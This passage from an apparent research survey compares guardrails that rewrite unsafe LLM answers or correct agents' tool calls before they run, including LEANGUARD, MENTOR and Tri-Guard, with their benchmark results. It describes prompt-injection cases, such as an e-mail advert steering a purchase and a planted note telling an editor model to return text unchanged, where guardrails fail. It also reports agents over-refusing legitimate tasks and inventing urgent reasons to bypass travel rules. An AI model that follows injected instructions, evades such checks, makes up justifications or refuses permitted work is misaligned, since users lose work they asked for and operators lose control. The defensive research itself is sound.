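Revision by the original model kept the answers useful but had only a small advantage over asking again. The two methods had almost identical final scores and usefulness (p = 0.177 for usefulness). Revision's pass rate was 7 percentage points higher on the five dimensions that Verma and colleagues consider fixable. They call the other three "structural" because output-level repair did not improve them. Of the 169 answers that still failed after revision, 112 failed because of the structural dimensions, and 21 had become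 worse.

The third experiment tested the same models on 400 scenarios with tool calls, under four conditions. Without a guardrail, the agents made unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs. Checking only their text reduced this to 8.1%, and checking each call before it ran reduced it to 7.7%. When the guardrail also sent feedback so that the agent could revise its plan, the rate was 7.1%, a third lower than without a guardrail (p = 0.007). Task completion stayed at about 71%.

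Letting agents revise their plans had no statistically significant extra benefit (p = 0.614). Agents made only 31 revisions, and none led to a different unsafe call. No single method suited every model. Claude's unsafe rate was 2.4% when the guardrail checked its text but 6.8% when the guardrail checked its calls. Verma and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to refuse in words when it also declines to act.

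### Rewriting compared with refusal

Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, provide stronger evidence because people judged the results. Their main test used 1,250 handwritten prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, with answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. They counted an outcome as useful if the user saw a harmless, relevant answer.

A commercial filter that blocked flagged answers gave a useful outcome for 85.7% of prompts. When a small model rewrote the flagged answers and the filter checked them once more, this rose to 95.0%, and the share of blocked prompts fell from 9.6% to 0.2%. Human reviewers judged all 117 rewrites that passed the filter to be safe and relevant. Both systems let through the same 30 harmful answers, which were never rewritten because the filter hadn't flagged them.

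Most of the gain came from undoing the filter's mistakes. The figures imply that it flagged 120 answers, of which people considered only 16 harmful. The other 104 were harmless and relevant, so a better assessor could have delivered them without rewriting.

The definition of usefulness also makes the rewrites look more useful than they are, because a refusal counts as useful if it refers to what the user asked. Hu and colleagues examined 109 rewritten answers and found that 72 were refusals of this kind. These averaged 61 words and replaced answers averaging 326. They didn't choose the sample to estimate proportions, but it shows that a "recovered" answer may be a more courteous refusal, which would be of little use to someone who asked about mould.

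A repeat of the comparison used 5,654 public prompts, answers from GPT-5 and a different filter. Useful outcomes rose from 92.6% to 96.0%, and the number of harmful answers shown again did not change, although this time language models did the judging.

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to teenagers' chatbots and rewrites refusals as well as unsafe answers. Four models produced 2,052 answers, mostly to questions from benchmarks on risks to minors. An automatic classifier labelled 25 of the answers unsafe, and 237 were refusals. Rewriting turned 177 of these 262 into safe answers that were not refusals. Success depended heavily on the model, with 95 of 99 answers fixed for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 31 of 91 for Llama-3.1-8B.

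So few of the answers were unsafe that this mainly measures how often an editor can undo a refusal. An and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, but a benchmark of risky questions presumably includes some that a chatbot should refuse.

### How the editor can go wrong

An editor may remove useful information along with harmful content. Hu and colleagues found that some rewritten answers about self-harm left out information about crisis services. The assessor checked for harmful content, not missing help, so it would not flag these omissions. An and colleagues address this by telling the editor what to add as well as what to remove. For self-harm, the editor must remove details of methods and encourage the user to seek support.

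**Invented facts.** A replacement paragraph about mould has to recommend something, and the editor may make up a product or a dilution. Ji and colleagues tested for this with a benchmark of common misconceptions and concluded that their correction model added no false information. Most of the 11 models became more reliable, but GPT-4's score fell by 0.2% to 1.2% with all three sizes of correction model. A small editor may have less factual knowledge than the model it corrects. The router in *PRIME Guardrails* can call tools for retrieval and fact-checking before it chooses a response.

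A rewrite can change the meaning of the text. In one of Park's examples, the confined editor changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment" and left the rest of the reprimand in place. Almost every word stayed the same, so a similarity score would rate the edit highly. LLaDA-Guard's editor replaced a request about ways to cause the end of the world with a safe but different one, about ways to "understand the concept of the universe".

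Small shifts in meaning are harder to notice. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used a language model to rewrite bad medical advice in training data, not in live answers. Only 0.8% of the corrections still scored as bad advice. But a manual check of a separate set of paraphrases found that "often considered harmless" had become "completely safe". Park recommends assessing separately whether a rewrite removes harm and whether it preserves meaning, because a good average can hide a failure on either.

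An editor can also misjudge an answer because it doesn't have the question. If a user asks whether to mix bleach and vinegar and the model replies "Yes, half and half", the assessor in Databricks' gateway receives only the reply, which looks harmless on its own.

**Needless edits.** When An and colleagues rewrote every answer, 9.1% of the final answers were refusals, compared with 3.8% when they rewrote only the faulty ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting everything raised refusals from 17.4% to 24.8%, even though the editing was meant to reduce them. The warm-up in *Aligner* teaches a model to copy acceptable text, but a copy can still contain errors. Having the editor return an empty string or a "not flagged" verdict is safer, because the guardrail can then deliver the stored original.

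The editor may follow instructions contained in the answer it is revising. For example, a user could ask the chatbot to end its answer with a note saying that a chemist has approved the text and that the editor must return it unchanged. Databricks sends the guardrail's instructions and the text as separate messages with different roles. The prompt in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* places the conversation between two passages of instructions. Separate roles make the boundary between instructions and text clearer, but a model may still ignore it. Ray's experiments showed how easily false claims of approval can mislead an assessor.

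Limiting what the editor model can do gives stronger protection. If it can only mark spans of text for ordinary code to delete, a hijacked editor can leave harmful text in place or cut too much, but it can't add text.

### Time and model calls

A loop that allows K rewrites can add up to K rewrites and K + 1 assessments after the original answer. With a limit of three, that is up to seven extra steps, each of which may call a language model. An answer that passes the first assessment needs no further steps.

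The time a rewrite takes depends heavily on the components used. In the main test by Hu and colleagues, a rewrite took 13.8 seconds on average when a language model first classified the user's intent and the type of harm. Small classifiers that read a model's hidden states did the same job almost instantly and cut the total to 0.47 seconds. These classifiers use geometry only to choose the editing instructions. With GPT-5 as the editor, a rewrite took more than 17 seconds. These figures exclude the time spent on the original answer and the filter's two checks.

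Only 9.6% of prompts led to a rewrite, so the faster version added an average of 0.045 seconds per prompt. But users whose answers are rewritten wait for the full delay, and even users whose answers pass can't see them appear word by word unless the operator is willing to withdraw text that users have already read.

A slow editor can also cause the user to get a refusal instead of a rewrite. Databricks allows two attempts of 15 seconds each, then blocks the request if the guardrail still has no usable result. To save time, an operator could run the slow assessment only in doubtful cases. In Verma and colleagues' first experiment, 26.2% of answers in the quarter with the lowest confidence ratings failed, compared with 0.56% in the quarter with the highest. However, the same evaluator supplied both the ratings and the verdicts.

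## Correcting an agent's tool calls

Small errors matter more in tool calls than in prose. Two versions of the mould answer can differ in a hundred words and both be fine, but one wrong digit in a refund's order number can send the money to another customer. Calls also take effect as soon as they run, and some, such as sending an e-mail, can't be undone, so a guardrail has to correct a call before it runs. The agent also needs to be told about the correction, because it plans its next step around the call it made. If it requests a refund of 900 and the guardrail lowers it to 500, an agent that hasn't been told will promise the customer 900.

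A guardrail can repair the call directly, by changing 900 to 500, or return it to the agent for revision. The agent can then ask for approval, lower the amount or look up what the customer paid. Direct repair is quicker, and the operator knows what will run. Revision leaves the decision with the agent, which has the whole conversation as context, but the agent may repeat the call, give up or find another way to break the rule.

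Most systems that researchers have tested return the call to the agent. The systems described here represent their policies with trained language models, database rules or logical formulas, and none uses a geometric region.

### Returning the call with a warning

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect agents from harmful requests and from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. Its assessor, TS-Guard, is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Before each tool call runs, TS-Guard reads the user's request, the task history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and how unsafe the call is.

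If the call looks unsafe, the agent receives all of this and tries again. TS-Guard checks every call, including the new attempt.

Mou and colleagues compared this with LlamaFirewall, a guardrail that ends the task when it detects an attack, using TS-Guard as the assessor in both. They ran the comparison on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of attacks on agents. These are the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

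| | No guardrail | End the task | Return for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo: user tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
| ASB, injection in the user's request: attacks | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| ASB, injection in the user's request: tasks | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB, injection in a tool's output: attacks | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
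| ASB, injection in a tool's output: tasks | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Ending the task stopped almost the same share of attacks as returning the call to the agent, but agents completed more tasks when they could revise. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also had a separate input filter. TS-Guard's training data included three of ASB's ten domains, so AgentDojo is the better test of how it performs with unfamiliar tools.

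On AgentDojo, the agent completed more tasks with the guardrail than without it, because the feedback returned it to the user's task after attacks had diverted it. An agent that already resists most attacks can gain less this way. AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B only 18% of the time without the guardrail, and adding the guardrail left its task completion at about 43%.

An agent does better when the feedback explains what is wrong with its call. When Mou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B the full analysis on ASB, 7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 58% of tasks. With only the safety rating, 26% of attacks succeeded and it completed 52%. The longer feedback increased the amount the agent had to read on AgentDojo by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen2.5-14B. But GPT-4o took an average of 3.8 steps per task instead of 6.4, because it spent less effort on the attacker's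 goals.

### Choosing between refusal and revision

An agent might propose a harmful call because the user asked for it or because an attacker hijacked a legitimate task. Revising the call is pointless if the user's own goal is harmful. If the task was hijacked, refusing it prevents the harmful call but still lets the attacker keep the user from getting what she asked for.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a 9-billion-parameter assessor called Tri-Guard to tell these cases apart. It reads much the same material as TS-Guard, along with the short plan that the agent writes before each call. It comments on the user's intent, the agent's plan, whether the two match and what the security risks are, then chooses one of three decisions:

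- **Proceed:** the call runs.
- **Update:** the agent gets the comments and revises its plan, and Tri-Guard checks the result.
- **Refuse:** the agent writes a refusal and the task ends.

If Tri-Guard still requires changes after three attempts, the task ends without the tool call. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93.4% led to a final decision after one revision and only 2.5% reached the limit.

To build the training data, Sun and colleagues had agents carry out tasks from a collection of 5,288. They labelled the results according to how each task was set up: "proceed" for harmless behaviour, "update" for a legitimate task that an injection had hijacked, and "refuse" for a harmful request that the agent obeyed. GPT-5.4 wrote the comments, and the researchers discarded any whose decision disagreed with the label.

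They then compared Tri-Guard with ToolSafe on ASB. For injections in tool outputs, the table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | No guardrail | ToolSafe | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99.5% / 1.6% | 10.2% / 16.0% | 6.1% / 61.6% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 60.2% / 57.7% | 2.9% / 10.1% | 7.7% / 75.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 88.7% / 36.4% | 4.7% / 10.2% | 6.1% / 81.3% |
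| GPT-5.1 | 27.4% / 70.4% | Not reported | 11.4% / 72.8% |

ToolSafe stopped slightly more attacks for Kimi and Gemini, but both agents completed far fewer tasks with it than with no guardrail. This conflicts with the results Mou and colleagues reported for ToolSafe, their own system. The two groups used different agents and different versions of the attacks, and Sun and colleagues were testing a competitor. One possible explanation is that some agents abandon the whole task when warned about one call. Sun and colleagues found that Gemini refused 92% of these tasks under ToolSafe.

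A comparison that doesn't depend on ToolSafe gives better evidence for the third option. Sun and colleagues put the untrained version of Tri-Guard's base model into the same loop, with the same three decisions available. When tool outputs contained injections, the four agents completed an average of 27% of tasks, and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. With the trained model, they completed 73% of tasks, and 7.8% of attacks succeeded. The untrained model could recognise danger, but it usually refused.

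When the injection was in the user's own request, training raised task completion from 26% to 65% but more than doubled the share of successful attacks, from 5.6% to 13.0%. The agent still has the attacker's text in its context when it revises, so each time it gets another chance to continue, it may follow the attacker's instruction.

### Checking where a value came from

Sometimes the problem with a tool call is where its arguments came from. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reorder a shirt. During checkout, the agent opens the user's e-mail to find a verification code and reads an advertisement that tells it to buy diet pills too. The resulting purchase call is well formed and names a real product, but the product number came from an e-mail instead of the user's order history.

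The system stores the prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs as rows in database tables. It treats a proposed call as a request to add a row, and checks which earlier rows the new one derives from. In the shirt example, the policy requires the product number to come from the T-shirt's row in the order history. This check doesn't involve a language model. A policy can include one to judge questions of meaning, such as whether a file contains a secret key, but that part of the check can then make the mistakes language models usually make.

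If the call breaks a policy, the system sends the agent the failed rule, a message written for that rule, and the names of the tables that contain acceptable values. The agent must then write a database query that selects the values for the new call. The system checks the result and its origin before running the tool. This method falls somewhere between revision and direct repair, because the agent chooses the record but the query copies the number from it. If the agent copies a number from the advertisement instead, the system rejects the call under the same rule.

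Summers and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks, including AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which contains the shopping tasks. The attack success rate fell from 30–74% to at most 14%, and to zero on AgentDyn. Task success rose by up to 12.7%.

These results depend on having a suitable policy for each task. A language model drafted the policies from the users' requests and the tool descriptions, and people checked them. A shop can use the same rule for every customer, such as requiring refunds to go to a payment method in the order record. An assistant that accepts any request would constantly need new rules. Summers and colleagues leave fully automatic policy writing to future work.

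### Telling the agent what to do next

Company procedures often require some actions and forbid others. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) uses a travel manual as an example. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. In the paper's tests, unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked a trip. Blocking bad calls doesn't help an agent that can't work out which call to make next.

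MENTOR starts with a group of language models that translate the manual into temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. With x as the origin and y as the destination, the rule about distances becomes

¬book(x, y) W checked(x, y),

which means that the agent may not book a trip from x to y until it has checked the distance between them. Another formula requires a booking to succeed eventually. A program turns the formulas into a game in which the agent picks the calls and the environment picks their results. By analysing the game in advance, the program finds the calls after which a violation is unavoidable and the calls that bring the agent closer to finishing. A separate solver checks the arguments, such as the class of the seat.

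While the agent works, another language model translates the task and the tool results into the terms the formulas use. MENTOR then checks each proposed call. A safe call with permitted arguments runs, but if it makes no progress, the agent also gets advice on what would make progress. MENTOR blocks any other call and suggests a missing step or corrected arguments. For example, if the agent tries to book business class without a reason, the solver can suggest economy, but the agent has to make the new call itself.

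MENTOR also blocks the agent from declaring the task finished while a duty remains. If the agent still has to book a train, for example, MENTOR can name the booking as the next step. It can't force the agent to make the booking, just as Schneider's monitors could not force a provider to deliver a service.

Anand and colleagues built two ways to deliver these corrections. The prompt shield puts the advice into the tool's output, where the agent reads it. The token shield acts earlier, while the model is writing the call. A language model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. The token shield rules out tokens that would produce an unsafe call and raises the probability of those that lead to a helpful one, so the agent never finishes writing the forbidden call and no correction has to be sent back. This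 requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which an operator who rents a model from a supplier may not have.

The evaluation used eight domains from three benchmarks to measure how well agents followed the manuals, and didn't test how well they resisted attacks. Small open models with MENTOR followed the manuals more often than large proprietary models without it. Anand and colleagues also found that the automatic scoring in one benchmark, SOP-Bench, passed some runs in which the agent called the right tools with the wrong values, because it didn't check the relevant arguments.

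The formal analysis depends on an accurate translation of the manual into formulas. The language models compare their formulas with test cases and revise them until the two agree. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

### Repair with a proof

If a solver can work out the corrected arguments, it could also run the corrected call. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, investigate this with policies written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their guardrail takes its facts from the company's records and a log of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed. It allows a call if and only if

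(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ends in an error).

Under the last condition, missing or malformed data leads to a denial. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules.

By default, LEANGUARD returns a denied call to the agent for revision, together with the rule it broke and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The tests used τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with five Qwen models as agents. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LEANGUARD, 68.9% when it only denied calls, and 70.9% when it also gave the rule and hint. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. However, the rule and hint significantly raised the share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly,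 from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02).

On another benchmark, DTap, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded in 57.9% of unguarded runs and 5.9% of guarded ones. But guarded agents also completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, mainly because the policy let them read records but not change them. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changing records, completion stayed at 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

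Sankar and colleagues also ran ToolSafe's assessor on τ²-bench. A call that broke the formal rules took effect in 2.0% of episodes without a guardrail and 1.6% with ToolSafe, which was not a significant improvement. LEANGUARD's figure was necessarily zero, because the measure used LEANGUARD's own rules. Still, ToolSafe's result suggests that an assessor trained to recognise attacks won't necessarily enforce an airline's rules on cancellations.

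The repair procedure looks for a permitted call close to the one the agent proposed. Let x be the original arguments and C a finite list of possible replacements. The procedure searches for an x′ such that

x′ ∈ C, EditOK(x, x′) holds, and the policy allows the call with x′.

The condition EditOK specifies which changes preserve the user's intent. Suppose an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100, and the agent tries to spend another 70. The procedure can reduce the amount to 40 if EditOK permits a smaller purchase. Numerical corrections like this are the simplest case of moving an action to the nearest allowed one. The search tries up to 32 replacements in order of preference and returns the first for which it can construct a proof. Lean's proof-checking component, the kernel, then verifies that proof.

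The agents in the experiment never received these repairs. Sankar and colleagues ran the search afterwards on the 1,613 calls the policy had denied. Editing the arguments could have fixed 252 of them, and the search found a proved repair for 88, in a median time of 2 milliseconds.

The search's success rate varied greatly by rule. It repaired 64 of 65 denied returns, mostly by sending the refund to the original payment method, and 18 of 52 flight changes, by charging a card instead of using a travel certificate. It repaired only 4 of 58 requests for payment of a telecom bill and none of 38 flight bookings.

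In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and it succeeded at the task in 16 of them. It succeeded in only 7 of the other 66 cases. This suggests that the search often found the right correction, although an agent that can find the correction itself is probably also better at the rest of the task.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof shows that the policy, as written in Lean, allows the edited call given a particular set of records and history. If the order changes before the call runs, the proof no longer applies, so LEANGUARD would check the edited call again like any other. The proof also assumes that the records are accurate and that every important call goes through the guardrail.

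A Lean proof does not show that the Lean rules match the company's policy. A language model drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people corrected them. The rules omit some requirements, such as when the agent may transfer a customer to a human. If someone had typed the refund limit as 5,000 instead of 500, Lean would prove that a refund of 900 was allowed.

Whether the repaired call still serves the user depends on EditOK, a condition that a person has to define. In one episode, an agent requested payment of a telecom bill that was not yet overdue. The search proved that the policy would allow a request for the customer's overdue bill instead. This was probably a good correction, since the same model made that switch itself after receiving feedback in another task with the same bills, and succeeded. But if a customer wanted to pay the newer bill early, the same correction would lead to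 the wrong payment, even though the proof would still be valid.

Consent raises a similar problem. In LEANGUARD, a customer's confirmation covers one exact action with its arguments, and the agent can use it only once. A customer who agrees to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate has not agreed to a charge on her card. A live system that made this repair would have to ask her again before running the call, which removes much of the advantage of a 2-millisecond search.

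LEANGUARD also checks only tool calls, so it can't prevent harmful replies to the user. On DTap, attacks that needed only a harmful reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without a guardrail.

### Who should make the correction

Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 denied calls by what would have fixed them, which gives the best available indication of how often each kind of correction could work:

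| What the call needed | Denials | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Different arguments | 252 | The guardrail or the agent |
| A different tool, usually because the agent had tried to operate the customer's own device | 534 | The agent |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 | The agent |
| The customer's approval | 185 | The customer, once the agent asks |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Nobody |
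| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 | Nobody |

Editing the arguments could have fixed at most 16% of these denials, and the search repaired 5%. More than half required the agent to use a different tool or do something else first. A guardrail that only changes values can't do either, so these cases favour revision by the agent. Prompt injection does too, because an agent that understands the warning can drop the attacker's payment and return to the user's task.

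Revision is unreliable, however. Even with LEANGUARD's feedback, agents repeated the same call after 22% of denials, and they eventually carried out fewer than one in ten of the denied actions. Letting agents revise their plans also gave no significant extra benefit in the RAIL Guard experiments. The large gains in ToolSafe and Tri-Guard came from tests full of attacks, where the agent already had a legitimate task to go back to, so they are weaker evidence that revision helps an agent that has simply misunderstood a rule.

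Direct repair looks most promising when a single argument is wrong and the company's records determine the right value. For example, when a refund must go to the original payment method, LEANGUARD could repair nearly all incorrect refund calls without another call to a language model. This result shows only which repairs exist, because Sankar and colleagues didn't test what happens when an agent receives one.

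*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a guardrail that writes small programs to check an agent's actions for risks and replaces some of the unsafe actions it finds. When a cube blocked the path of a robot arm that had to move a knife, EVOLVE moved the cube first, so the user still got what she asked for. In a simulated kitchen, it replaced an instruction to heat a phone in a microwave with one to put the phone on a table. This is safer, but it abandons the task. EVOLVE detected risks with 93.3% accuracy in 45 such household scenarios, though this figure doesn't measure whether the replacements were what users wanted.

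Before a separate audit, an average of over 20% of the checking programs that EVOLVE generated with two of its language models had security vulnerabilities.

Some corrections are not for the guardrail or the agent to make. If a customer is owed 900 and the limit is 500, only the manager has the authority to approve an exception. Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, include this option in a guardrail for systems of one or more agents. The system's owner assigns one of four decisions to each kind of violation:

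- **Allow** lets the event go ahead.
- **Reflection** gives the agent feedback so that it can correct its course, but doesn't block the event.
- **Confirmation** pauses the event until the user approves it, and is meant for ambiguous or sensitive actions.
- **Block** stops the event.

When checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. If one check of a refund calls for reflection and another for confirmation, the refund waits for approval. Reflection alone would be a poor choice for an irreversible payment, since the money might leave before the agent had reconsidered. Across six benchmarks and three agent models, MAS-Guard reduced attack success by 71.5% to 86.3%, and performance on ordinary tasks did not fall below the normal range for unguarded agents. These figures are for the system as a whole, so they don't show how much confirmation contributed.

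Asking a person for approval helps only if that person sees the actual tool call. In Sankar and colleagues' τ²-bench tests, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of the approvals it recorded were wrong, including one that did not preserve the user's payment limit. A manager who approves "the refund for the faulty appliance" hasn't necessarily agreed to a refund of 900, so the approval request should state the amount, the order and the receiving account.

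## Moving an action to the nearest allowed one

LEANGUARD looked for a permitted call by working through a list of replacements. When the faulty argument is a number, a guardrail can calculate the replacement directly. Let a be the action the agent proposes and C the safe set, which here contains every action the policy allows. The corrected action is

a′ = the x in C that minimises dist(a, x),

where dist measures how far apart two actions are. For the refund, C contains the amounts from 0 to 500, so a proposal of 900 becomes 500. Engineers call this clipping.

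The formula satisfies soundness because every candidate comes from C and therefore obeys the policy. It satisfies non-interference because a proposal already in C is at distance zero from itself, so it passes unchanged. Both properties depend on a reliable test for membership of C, and C must contain at least one action.

### Who chooses the distance

As with shields, which allowed action is nearest depends on how the designer measures distance, and a policy rarely specifies that. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 papers on learning agents with hard safety guarantees, and its general formula leaves the choice of distance open.

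Suppose the limit of 500 covers cash and store credit together, and the agent proposes 500 in cash plus 200 in credit. With straight-line distance, the nearest allowed combination is 400 in cash and 100 in credit. If the designer weights squared changes in cash three times as heavily as squared changes in credit, the nearest combination is 450 in cash and 50 in credit. If distance is the total amount removed, every way of removing 200 is equally near, including cancelling the credit and leaving the cash alone.

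Some arguments have no useful measure of distance between their values. For example, the valid order number closest to a mistyped one probably belongs to another customer. Krasowski and colleagues warn that designers may be unable to define a distance when actions are separate options instead of points on a scale.

The shape of the safe set also affects whether there can be more than one nearest allowed action. If a shop allows refunds of up to 500 or of the full purchase price, and the appliance cost 1,300, then a proposed refund of 900 is 400 away from both 500 and 1,300. Such a tie can't occur with straight-line distance if the set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line between any two of its points.

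Clipping also moves every excessive proposal to the edge of the allowed set. With a refund limit of 500, the customer gets 500 whether the agent proposes 600 or 5,000, so a guardrail that only lowers refunds still lets an attacker collect 500.

The nearest allowed action isn't always the best one. Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of correction on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, but replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. This method swaps an unsafe action for a random safe action or the output of a backup controller, neither of which has to resemble the original. The agents were still learning, and random replacements can help a learner explore. A shop wouldn't want to issue a random refund between 0 and 500, even though the amount would respect the limit.

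### Auton's "constraint manifold"

Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, describe an architecture for company agents that corrects the agent's probabilities instead of its chosen action. The policy is a list of predicates c₁, …, cₖ, each of which returns 1 if an action passes and 0 if it doesn't. One predicate might require read-only access to a database, and another might forbid sending personal data outside the company. The "constraint manifold" is the set of actions that pass every test:

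C = {a : cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i}.

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat, with a fixed number of dimensions, when one zooms in on any point. The surface of a ball, for example, looks like a plane up close. The definition of C doesn't ensure that C is a manifold. Suppose an agent may compensate a customer with cash, credit or a voucher, but only one of them. With an axis for each, the allowed points form three lines that meet at zero, and that junction doesn't look like a single line or a plane however far one zooms in. Cao and colleagues' example of an action space, all valid statements in the database language SQL, is a collection of separate strings. This could be called a manifold of dimension zero, but it has no directions to move in.

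The correction doesn't need any directions. Let p(a) be the probability that the agent gives to action a, and p(C) the total probability of all allowed actions. The guardrail replaces p with

p_safe(a) = p(a) / p(C) if a is in C, and 0 otherwise.

This is renormalisation, which removes the forbidden actions and scales up the rest until their probabilities add to 1. Cao and colleagues call it projecting the agent's action policy onto the manifold. The set changes what the agent does only through a yes-or-no test of each action, and the calculation involves no distance between actions.

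Cao and colleagues argue that this is more robust than filtering finished outputs, because filtering requires anticipating every possible violation. But someone still has to write the predicates, and any violation they don't cover stays inside C. The paper presents a design, without experiments that might show how often this happens.

### Two projections of one refund

Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.6 to paying 900, 0.1 to paying 500 and 0.3 to escalating to a manager. Clipping changes 900 to 500 whenever the agent chooses it and leaves the other two actions unchanged. Renormalising removes the option of paying 900 and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.4. The last column shows a third method, token masking.

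| Action | Agent's own probability | After clipping | After renormalising | After token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 900 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 500 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Escalate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

After clipping, the customer will probably get 500 at once. After renormalising, the case will probably go to a manager.

Researchers call both operations projection because clipping finds the nearest amount and renormalising finds the nearest probability distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) states the renormalising result for the choice of a single token, and it also holds for a choice among whole actions. By this measure, the renormalised distribution is 0.92 away from the agent's original one, and the clipped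 distribution is 1.36 away. Krasowski and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using "projection" only for finding the nearest action and calling the renormalising formula "masking".

The better method for the shop depends on what went wrong. If the agent was right to pay and only got the amount wrong, clipping is sensible. Renormalising has the same effect as drawing again until an allowed action comes up, so it works well only if the agent's other likely actions are good. In this example, the agent gave 0.3 to escalation. If it had given that 0.3 to closing the ticket without a reply, closing it would have become the most likely outcome. An agent that is almost certain about paying 900 is a harder case, because renormalising then scales up the probabilities of whatever unlikely actions remain, however odd they are. If the agent gives allowed actions no probability, the formula divides by zero.

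### What token masking does instead

A language model writes a call token by token and doesn't hold a list of complete actions with a probability for each. Auton's runtime therefore sets to zero the probability of any token that would lead to an unsafe action. This keeps the final call inside C if the runtime can always identify those tokens, but the resulting probabilities don't generally match those in Cao and colleagues' formula.

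In the refund example, suppose the agent writes the name of the tool first, choosing "pay" with probability 0.7 and "escalate" with probability 0.3. Masking leaves "pay" available because the call could still end in 500. Once the agent has written "pay", 500 is the only amount allowed, so it gets the full 0.7, the same result as clipping. Cao and colleagues remark that their projection preserves the order of preference among safe actions. The formula does, but masking reverses the order here, because the agent originally preferred escalating to paying 500 by three to one.

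*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking and the formula can differ in this way. To match the formula, the guardrail would have to weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to finish an allowed output after it. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes this calculation as generally impractical. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the model gives the 17 allowed strings equal probability, so each should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives one of them 1/2.

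MENTOR's token shield faces the same problem. Anand and colleagues treat a tool's name as unsafe only if every call to that tool would be unsafe, so "pay" would remain available here too. Their shield also favours calls that advance the task, so it isn't designed to reproduce the agent's original preferences.

### Filters for robots

So far the guardrail has checked one action at a time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes the basic problem of safety-critical control as actions that break no rule now but make a later failure unavoidable, as with the car that no longer has room to brake. The safe set therefore has to exclude situations where no harm has happened yet but failure can no longer be avoided.

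Robotics engineers handle this with a safety filter, a component that monitors another controller's commands and adjusts them when they would lead to a failure. Engineers can build the filter without knowing how that controller works, and the controller can even be a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) presents a filter for racing drivers that changes their actions as little as possible.

One common type of filter uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set. For example, a robot that responds instantly to commands might be limited to approaching a wall at 0.5h metres per second, where h is its distance from the wall in metres. If the controller outputs a speed of 8 metres per second when the robot is 10 metres away, the filter sends 5, the nearest allowed speed. At 2 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, so the robot slows down as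 it approaches and never touches the wall. For many machines, a computer can find the nearest allowed action quickly. Finding a suitable barrier function is harder, especially when obstacles move.

Another type of filter sends a command only if it has planned further commands that would bring the machine to a known safe condition, such as standing still. It chooses the command closest to the controller's proposal for which such a plan exists. If it can't find a new plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the old one. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this idea to cars at the limits of their handling.

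*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three related methods that rely on a backup controller and compares when each leaves the original command unchanged. This comparison is again about non-interference, and a filter with a better backup can interfere less.

The guarantees depend on a model of the machine and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues state that their provably safe methods don't apply without one. An engineer can write down how a drone responds to its motors, but nobody has a comparable model of how a customer will respond to a message.

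### Recovery for language-model agents

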